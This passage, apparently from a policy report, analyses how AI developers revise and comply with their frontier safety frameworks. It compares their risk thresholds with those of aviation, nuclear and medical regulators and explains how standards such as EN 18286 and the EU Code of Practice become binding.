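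Every developer can also argue that the others would continue if it stopped. If all of them accept this argument, none will stop, even if all would prefer to. By mid-2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But the Future of Life Institute points out that each proposal required well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together on terms they could verify, and that no company offered to go first. The argument therefore supports a rule that binds everyone more than it supports leaving the decision to each company. GovAI says that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should be lobbying harder for such a rule.

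Dropping a promise openly has some merit if the company wasn't going to keep it. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive protections or a pause. GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, partly because Anthropic hadn't weakened its existing protections. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitment but not the new Risk Reports.

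### Smaller amendments to the same policy

Some of Anthropic's other changes got less attention. GovAI's comparison of the versions shows that the automated-research threshold was a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 crossed this threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of a misaligned model.

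Version 3.0 removed that threshold two weeks after Anthropic's notice about Opus 4.6, and kept only the much higher one based on a doubling of AI progress. Anthropic's new Risk Reports cover some of what the formal case would have covered, but the company still removed a limit just as its models were getting close to it. The new version also left out radiological and nuclear risks and no longer mentioned cyber operations, which the old policy had kept under assessment. GovAI found no explanation in the policy for either omission.

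The timing was also awkward in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of protection, ASL-3, in the same month that it first put those protections into effect. The standard no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting unrestricted access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the model's refusals than through theft by a few employees. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, and an outside regulator might have accepted it, but would probably have wanted to hear it before the deadline.

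Some revisions tightened the rules. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it loosened the rules on two points. It clarified that the automated-research threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed level because other factors slowed it down. It also reduced the number of employees with whom it had to share completely unredacted Risk Reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200, saying that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

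### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework already lets it relax its safeguards after a rival releases a less protected model, so it did not need to drop a pledge to allow for competition. The framework's stated reason is that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's model, blocking the same help in ChatGPT prevents less harm.

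The condition that OpenAI stay stricter than the rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, the condition requires very little, and the main protection left is OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk.

Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind added a similar provision in version 3.0 of its framework, which lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that only matches a competitor's dangerous model might not cross it. When companies measure themselves against each other, one company's lower standard can give others a reason to lower theirs. The Frontier Model Forum counters that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

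Google DeepMind announced version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025 as a strengthening. The new version did strengthen the framework in some ways, by adding harmful manipulation and expanding coverage of misalignment, but much of the wording became vaguer. One threshold for automated research had given doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but now refers only to "historical rates". An "appropriate governance function" replaced three named internal councils that might review decisions. Google DeepMind also now says that it may, rather than will, update its safety arguments as it learns more.

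xAI made the same change from "would" to "may" throughout its framework between February and August 2025. It had promised in the first version to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and in the second it said only that it might. It also withdrew a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The SaferAI researchers found no clear justification for these changes at either company, in contrast to Anthropic's long account of its own. The companies may have improved their internal practice while simplifying the public text, but outsiders have no way to tell.

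The wording of a developer's framework matters more now that California can fine the developer for breaking it, although what legally counts as a violation is still unclear. The law gives companies a reason to keep their promises and to make fewer of them.

### Disputes over compliance

Six companies agreed in Seoul to publish a framework but did not, which is the clearest breach of a public commitment. When a company has published a framework, disputes are usually about the wording or the timing.

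xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report a model's test results. Stelling and colleagues say this broke a commitment in xAI's framework to share such results. xAI did publish a card in August, so the dispute is partly about whether results count as shared if they arrive weeks after the public has the model.

A second problem with Grok 4 was that its results on cyber tests exceeded specific capability thresholds in xAI's February draft framework. The final framework, published in August after the model's release, no longer contained those thresholds. When a company removes a limit after exceeding it, outsiders have little reason to rely on the next one, though xAI could reply that a draft does not bind anyone.

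Anthropic has been more open about its own lapses. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several requirements it had not met exactly. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, it had not designed the tests to provide the required safety margin, which was meant to give warning before a model with six times the effective computation reached a dangerous level.

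Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, which is easy to believe of a three-day delay. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full abilities can make it look safer than it is. Anthropic said it had begun tracking those gaps.

Anthropic also changed the rules it had broken. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because it thought the shorter interval led to rushed work, and replaced the fixed safety margin with a general requirement to estimate future progress. Both changes may have been sensible, but Anthropic itself had found the breaches, assessed how serious they were and rewritten the requirements. Similarly, it was up to OpenAI to interpret its own instruction to halt work on Astra.

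## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Anthropic could drop its fixed safety margin because it had chosen the margin itself. Someone has to choose any limit on danger, because engineers can estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill, but whether that risk is acceptable is a value judgement. In aviation and nuclear power, public authorities made that judgement decades ago and expressed it in numbers, some of which rest on quite rough assumptions.

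### One in a billion flight hours

The best-known figure in aviation is that a system failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. British regulators worked it out in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers on showing that an aircraft's systems are safe enough, gives the derivation:

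1. Severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. The regulators estimated that about 10% of these accidents came from the aircraft's systems. Systems as a whole should therefore cause fewer than 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ severe accidents per hour.
3. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results, which was impractical. The regulators assumed instead that an aircraft has at most 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

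Older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, follows the same steps and admits that the figure of 100 is assumed "arbitrarily".

If an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet will fly 90 million hours, and a failure exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of ever happening. But if the type had 100 different possible failures, each at the limit, it would suffer about nine accidents. The FAA says the figures are not its goals for accident rates. It has kept them since the Concorde era because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

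Less serious failures may happen more often:

| Failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

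The guide uses numbers, but the binding rule requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable" and prohibits any single fault from causing one. A manufacturer can't normally meet the second requirement by calculating that a vital part will almost never break. The FAA treats a good calculation as some evidence that a design complies, but not necessarily enough.

The FAA also doesn't require a probability that nobody can calculate. Evacuations vary too much for anyone to work out how likely a given failure of emergency equipment is to matter, so the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests. Testing every possible state of complex software may be impossible, so manufacturers can rely on a disciplined development process, which must be more rigorous where a malfunction would do more damage.

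The software rule is a useful precedent for AI, since nobody can test every state of a language model either. But the process works by listing everything the software must do and checking the design against that list. Developers train a language model on examples and have no such list for most of what it can do.

### The US nuclear safety goals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, started from the other risks people face. Its 1986 policy statement set two numerical objectives, as described in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*:

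- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

If one person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the limit for deaths from reactor accidents is one in 2 million. If one in 500 dies of cancer, the limit for deaths from cancer caused by the plant is one in 500,000.

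The NRC chose 0.1% because it thought people living or working near a plant would then have no special reason to worry about it. Its advisory committee had earlier suggested a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant was estimated to kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. The committee proposed that delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant should never exceed 10 for the same amount of electricity, and should ideally stay below two. The committee also wanted to give extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once. The final policy kept a general goal that nuclear power should be about as safe as competing ways of generating electricity, or safer.

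An individual's risk of death depends on the reactor, where people live and how far radiation spreads. NRC staff therefore use a simpler measure, core damage frequency, which is how often a reactor's core is expected to suffer severe damage. If all 94 U.S. reactors were exactly at the benchmark of once in 10,000 years of operation, core damage would occur at one of them about once a century on average.

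The NRC included this figure in a trial policy in 1983, left it out of the final one in 1986, and in 1990 called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". Its staff also spent several years trying to define a "large release" of radioactive material, for a related goal that such releases should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. They gave up in 1993 after concluding that any definition would make the goal far stricter than the limits on deaths.

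None of these numbers is a condition of a reactor's licence. In 1990 the NRC decided that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. A plant must comply with the NRC's detailed regulations, and the NRC uses the safety goals to help judge whether those regulations are strict enough and decide when to order improvements at existing plants. Behrens and Özcan write that the NRC requires operators to demonstrate that they meet the core damage figure, but NRC staff wrote in a paper that the policy "was not a regulation".

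By contrast, applicants must meet limits on radiation dose. The NRC's new framework for licensing reactors, Part 53, has a dose limit of 25 rem for the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). The limit applies at set distances from the reactor. Americans receive about 0.6 rem a year on average.

For other accidents, Part 53 lets applicants propose their own measures of overall risk and their own targets, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* argues that the rule never clearly defines "safe enough", leaving applicants unsure what the NRC will accept. An AI developer also proposes its own measures and targets, but a reactor company can't build until the NRC agrees to its proposals.

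### Britain's upper and lower limits

British nuclear regulators use two limits for the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). A risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".

Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It has to keep adding protections until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. An operator therefore can't refuse a cheap improvement just because its plant is already under the upper limit. The regulator judges each plant's case individually.

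Critics say ALARP is vague, encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation. The United States has a similar principle for radiation, "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing that phrase from its radiation rules while keeping the dose limits, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

Regulators disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for an accident with 1,000 deaths. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a yearly chance of one in 10,000 was unacceptable and one in a million was acceptable. Under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, the acceptable chance was one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times lower than the British level.

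Regulators have set limits on acceptable risk by looking at risks people already take, copying other industries or countries, or weighing costs against benefits. Koessler and colleagues, who worked at GovAI, found that most regulators seem to have copied and that few did a systematic analysis. An AI regulator can't look up the correct limit in an older industry, and will have to choose one and defend it. A company that sets its own limit must do the same, but it has less claim to decide for the public. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to set these limits.

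### Weighing benefits in medicine

Medicine has no general limit comparable to one in a billion. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether each drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who will take it. The FDA may approve a chemotherapy drug that kills some patients because the cancer would kill more, but it would reject a headache tablet with the same death rate. FDA reviewers consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, what the trials showed, and whether warnings or restrictions would reduce the harm. The company supplies most of the evidence they review.

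The approach to medical devices is closer to that of AI companies. Manufacturers commonly follow ISO 14971, an international risk management standard that doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Each manufacturer sets its own criteria, taking account of regulations, the state of the art and the concerns of the people affected. It then lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the results with its criteria.

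If a risk is too high, the manufacturer should first try to design it out, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. If the risk is still too high and reducing it further isn't practicable, the manufacturer must show that the medical benefits outweigh it. The manufacturer also has to judge the device's overall remaining risk and revisit its estimates when it receives reports from actual use.

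A maker of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, might decide that a fatal overdose must happen less than once in 10 million uses. For higher-risk devices, outside reviewers then check the company's risk criteria and estimates. These reviewers work at the FDA or, in Europe, at a private body authorised by a government. They can reject the estimates, judge the criteria too loose, or keep the product off the market.

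OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks resemble this process, except that no outsider has to agree before a release.

Medicine's way of weighing benefits is also harder to apply to AI. A patient with a pump gets the benefit and bears most of the risk, usually after a doctor has explained it. The victims of a biological attack might never have used the model that helped the attacker. When Anthropic argues in a Risk Report that its models' benefits justify their risks, it weighs gains to itself, its customers and others against possible harm to people who had no say.

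### What capability thresholds leave out

AI companies have few limits of this kind, partly because their capability thresholds leave out how likely harm is.

A model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon is much more dangerous if anyone can download it than if only 200 vetted laboratories can use it. The risk also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, how skilled they are, and how well hospitals and governments would respond. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe and paid little attention to how likely that was. They warn that this can make thresholds too strict, because something else may prevent the harm. It could also make them too lax if there are more attackers than the company assumes.

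Capabilities are much easier to test than risk, however. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies keep relying mainly on capability thresholds, but use risk thresholds to help decide where to put them:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable, for example as a number of deaths a year.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the steps from a model's abilities to harm.
3. Use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.
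4. Make that level the capability threshold, and require safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit.

One advantage is that a company can measure the risks of both cyberattacks and biological weapons in a common unit, expected deaths, and see whether it is much stricter about one than the other. The company also has to say how much risk it will accept before it sees the results. If it decided afterward, with a product ready to launch, it would have more reason to find the results acceptable.

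But a fixed limit gives the company a new reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing each estimate among several assessors so that no one person controls the result. For a biological attack, different people could estimate the chances of getting the idea, acquiring the material, producing enough of it, preparing it and releasing it. A regulator could also check the company's estimates or make its own.

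The choice of baseline can also change the result. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk a model adds. They warn that if companies may include their rivals' future models in the baseline, each can justify acting recklessly because it expects the others to do the same. The provisions that let OpenAI and Google DeepMind take competitors' models into account raise the same problem.

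The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closer to this approach than American law does. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. They can express the estimate in words, scores or figures. They must also set their own criteria for accepting the risk, justify them and allow a safety margin. If a risk doesn't meet the criteria, they may not go ahead.

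The code requires signatories to define their risk tiers by capabilities, and lets them add risk estimates. It sets no maximum number of deaths or maximum probability. A developer has to send its framework to the EU's AI Office, so an outsider at least sees the reasoning. As with ISO 14971, the developer chooses the criteria, but the code doesn't require it to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a model.

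### Calculating expected deaths

A simple risk model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each tries, how much the AI model adds to the chance of success, and how many people die in a successful attack. The figures below are illustrative.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups willing to attempt a biological attack | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
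| Added chance of success because of the AI model | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| **Added deaths per year** | **1** | **81** | **6,561** |

In the middle column, 30 groups averaging 0.3 attempts a year make 9 attempts a year. An added 0.3% chance of success per attempt means 0.027 more successful attacks a year. At 3,000 deaths per attack, that is 81 more deaths a year.

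Each of the four estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the answer is off by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The highest possible result is therefore more than 6,000 times the lowest.

Errors often partly cancel out. If the four errors are independent and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the usual statistical method gives a combined factor of 3 raised to the square root of 4, or 9, and a 90% range of about 9 to 729 deaths a year. But the errors may well be related, because a model that makes success more likely could also attract more attackers.

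Suppose the limit is 100 deaths a year. The middle estimate of 81 is below it, but the range extends far above it. The average is higher than the middle estimate because the high possibilities lie further from 81 than the low ones do. If the possibilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 200, so the risk passes or fails depending on whether the rule uses the middle estimate or the average. The NRC's safety goals use the average, and the NRC warns that this doesn't remove the need to understand the uncertainty.

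The calculation can also start from a limit on deaths and work back to the model's allowed effect, as Koessler and colleagues propose. With a limit of 10 deaths a year and the other middle figures unchanged, the model may add at most 10 ÷ (9 × 3,000), or about 0.04 percentage points, to an attacker's chance of success. No practical trial could detect such a small difference directly. Testers would have to measure something easier, such as how many laboratory steps a novice completes with the model's help, and then estimate how this affects the chance of a real attack.

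Researchers have begun to build such models more carefully. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from SaferAI, presents nine, each for a different kind of cyberattack. The researchers divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Some estimates came from human experts and others from language models simulating experts. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a range of results.

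The SaferAI models connect a capability to a risk by using scores on cyber tests as inputs. This connection is their weakest part, because experts had to guess what a given score means for a real attack.

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Even with AI that capable, it fell back to 0.4% if AI models had stronger safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened.

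The added 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Across 8 billion people, that is a yearly risk of about one in 7 million per person, well below the level that British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable. But it is also a 1.2% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000. For the transport of dangerous substances, Britain treats a one in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 as unacceptable. The comparison is rough, since the 1.2% is a forecast for a whole technology and the one in 10,000 is a limit for a single activity, but it shows why regulators often set separate limits for the risk to an individual and the risk of many deaths at once. An AI limit based only on individual risk could permit a catastrophe that most people would find unacceptable.

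### Estimating without an accident record

The most common objection to such calculations is that AI has no history of catastrophes to learn from. If the illustrative middle estimates were exactly right, the model would cause one extra successful attack about every 37 years, so several years without an attack would be very little evidence of whether the estimate was correct.

Nuclear regulators in the 1950s also had too little experience to estimate how likely accidents were, according to the NRC. So they assumed severe accidents, used pessimistic figures for the consequences, and required several layers of protection. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, of Britain's atomic energy authority, proposed a limit that tied the acceptable frequency of an accident to the amount of radioactive iodine it released. In 1973 American regulatory staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in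 a million reactor-years, but they had no established method for checking whether a reactor met that figure until the Reactor Safety Study appeared in 1975.

Meltdowns were too rare to count, so the study broke an accident into smaller failures, such as those of pumps, valves and generators, which happen often enough to have a record. If a cooling pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and so does its backup, both should fail together once in 10,000 times. But if a flood could stop both pumps, they may fail together far more often. Analysts can also overlook a sequence of failures.

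In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and early the next year the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The NRC wrote in an early account of its methods that risk assessments were "not yet sufficiently precise" to do more than supplement its other ways of judging safety.

Later assessments of individual plants had similar trouble. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of nuclear safety regulation, compared two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah, but after recalculation the difference fell to a factor of two. At another type of plant, a backup shutdown system was calculated to be very reliable but was much less so in practice. A critic chose these examples,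 so they don't show how accurate the assessments were in general. But the Tennessee comparison changed sixfold without a new design, which is a good reason not to let a plant pass or fail on such a number alone.

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 increased the demand for numerical goals, even though the method of estimating risk was under attack. Two inquiries told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain more clearly how safe reactors should be. Its advisers accepted that no one could calculate risk precisely, but argued that regulators and industry would make more consistent decisions with estimates than without them. The NRC used the numbers to compare hazards and decide which improvements were worthwhile, but kept its detailed rules and safety margins.

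An AI risk model could use the same method, but with fewer reliable inputs. Cyberattacks are common enough to provide data, and trials can measure how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work, but there is no similar record of how many people would attempt a biological attack. Unlike mechanical faults, attackers also adapt to get around safeguards. A single trick that defeats a model's refusals might defeat other safeguards too, so multiplying their failure rates could make the model look much safer than it is. A developer may also replace its best model within months, whereas a reactor's design changes slowly over decades.

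The lack of an accident record is therefore a good argument against licensing models on a single calculated number, as the NRC concluded for reactors. It is a much weaker argument against estimating risk at all, because a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it estimates that level. Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them, and would give the estimates more weight as the methods improve.

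Better estimates would also need information that no single organisation has. Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on who might attack and which targets are vulnerable. In the illustrative table, a developer could test the added chance of success but would need a government's help to estimate the number of groups.

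## How safety standards become binding

Even if developers and governments pooled what they know about AI risks, they would still need agreed methods for estimating and reducing them. In older industries, engineers write such methods into standards. Private or international bodies publish most of these standards, and a company can ignore one unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

### Three routes into law

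A regulator can make a standard compulsory by naming it in a regulation, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The NRC has done this with the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a private professional body, writes and sells. Among other things, the code governs the metal, welds and inspections of a reactor's pressure vessel. The NRC's regulation names particular editions and adds conditions where the agency disagrees with the code. A new edition has no legal force until the NRC amends the regulation.

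A private body can't loosen a binding rule on its own. S.B. 53 has no step to prevent this, so a developer that amends its framework also changes what California can punish it for breaking.

The FAA takes a softer approach to DO-178C, the usual standard for how manufacturers develop aircraft software. RTCA, a non-profit that brings together manufacturers, airlines and government agencies, published it in 2011. DO-178C has 26 objectives for software whose failure would have minor effects and 71 for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The FAA accepts the standard as one means of compliance, but a manufacturer can use another method if it convinces the FAA that the method is good enough. Convincing the FAA takes time and may fail, so manufacturers have a strong reason to follow the standard.

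The European Union gives companies a legal advantage for following certain standards. European standards bodies write these "harmonised standards" at the European Commission's request. If the Commission finds that a standard reflects the law, it publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. As the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. A company may comply in some other way, but then it must prove that it complies.

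EN 18286, which covers quality management at organisations that provide AI systems, was the first standard to take this route for the EU AI Act. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal published a reference to it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

### Standards between countries

An airliner may cross several countries in a day, so governments have agreed on common minimum rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, adopts standards under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its Council adopts them by a two-thirds vote, but a majority of member states can still reject them. Each state then has to put the standards into its own law. Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable must notify ICAO of how its own practice differs.

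ICAO also audits governments to see whether they have adequate aviation laws, inspectors and licensing systems. It can't fine a government that does badly, but other countries can restrict that country's airlines. In May 2021 the FAA found that Mexico's oversight fell short of ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until the FAA restored the country's rating in September 2023.

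Nuclear safety has weaker international rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes detailed safety standards, but they mostly bind only the states that choose to adopt them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, binds its members to general duties, such as keeping the regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. Member governments normally report on their own plants every three years. Other members review the reports and ask questions, but the convention has no penalty for a poor report.

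After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that plants, including existing ones where possible, be able to prevent long-term contamination outside the site. Governments could not agree, and in 2015 they adopted a non-binding declaration instead. A country that uses its reactors mostly for domestic electricity has less to lose from foreign disapproval than one whose airlines want to land abroad.

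Medicine relies on cooperation between regulators. Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States founded the International Council for Harmonisation in 1990. It writes joint guidelines on matters such as how to run clinical trials. Each regulator applies them under its own law, and the FDA usually issues them as non-binding guidance. Companies still have a reason to follow them, because they can use much of the same evidence to apply for approval in several markets.

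Frontier models cross borders easily, so the need for market access could push AI companies to meet a safety standard, as it does in aviation. But a large market would first have to make access depend on that standard. In the "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026, Canada, France, four other countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The call doesn't make market access depend on those standards. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how the promises would be enforced.

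### General standards for AI

The best-known international AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to control its AI work. A company can pay a private auditor to certify that it has such a system, and a 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors. A certificate is evidence of orderly management, but the standard does not limit what a model may be able to do.

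ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary unless a customer or a law requires it. The European Commission decided that the standard's goals and definitions didn't match the quality management that the AI Act demands, and asked for EN 18286 instead. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, counted 44 standards published by the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI and 48 in development as of July. The unfinished ones include guidance on the risks of generative AI and a series on testing.

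In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, with four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. A 2024 supplement applies them to generative AI. Both documents are voluntary, but a law can give them some legal effect. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially followed the NIST supplement or a similar recognised framework. The Texas law mainly covers deliberate wrongs, such as designing AI to encourage self-harm, so it does little about catastrophic accidents. S.B. 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, but doesn't require them to meet any particular standard.

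The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the large developers, has published technical reports on subjects such as thresholds and tests for dangerous capabilities. These could be useful first drafts of a standard, since the members know a lot about testing frontier models. But the reports aren't binding, and the members have an interest in keeping the requirements manageable because they would have to comply with them.

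### Europe's late standards

In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. They missed the original April 2025 deadline and then an extended one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. By October 2026, only EN 18286 was finished. The others, on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, were still in development.

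Part of the delay may come from Europe's decision to write its own standards. The European trade union confederation ETUC (2024) reported that the responsible committee had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC, citing the "specificities of the European context".

Late standards then helped delay the law itself. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the law to postpone its high-risk rules, and the missing standards were one of the stated reasons. Most of these rules now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices apply from August 2028. When a law depends on a standard, the people writing the standard can affect when companies have to comply.

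Even if these standards had been finished on time, they would have had little effect on frontier models, because the Commission had requested them only for high-risk systems. As of October 2026, it had not requested any for general-purpose models.

The draft standard on risk management also lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*, it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. ISO 14971 does the same for medical devices.

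### The EU Code of Practice

For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on the Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the code with industry and other groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

The safety chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory must write a framework, identify and analyse risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and adopt safety and security measures. It must also report to the AI Office on each model and on serious incidents. Every signatory with a covered model must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code therefore requires Anthropic and OpenAI to assess manipulation,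 although neither company's best-known framework sets a threshold for it.

The code is also more specific than most company frameworks about who does what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign:

- **Oversight:** supervising how the company manages risk, for example through a committee of the board.
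- **Ownership:** managing the risks, which can fall to the executives in charge of building the models.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping with that work and checking it, often the job of a chief risk officer.
- **Assurance:** telling the board whether the whole process works, as internal auditors do.

The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The assurance role goes beyond most company frameworks, which leave out internal audit.

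The AI Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines. For signatories, the Commission says it will focus on monitoring whether they follow the code. Other companies must show in another way that they comply with the Act. The code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard because following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* notes that following the code doesn't by itself guarantee compliance.

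The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, according to the law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. Seven of the twelve companies with published frameworks are therefore committed to the safety chapter, all except Magic, Naver, Meta, G42 and Nvidia.

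A signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code says signatories will be invited to sign any updated version. Companies can decline an update that is much stricter, which gives the drafters a reason not to ask for too much. But a company that leaves is still subject to the AI Act and loses the simpler way of showing that it complies.

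### What frameworks and standards each lack

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000, which any organisation can use; ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI; and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices. It found useful material in both, and large gaps.

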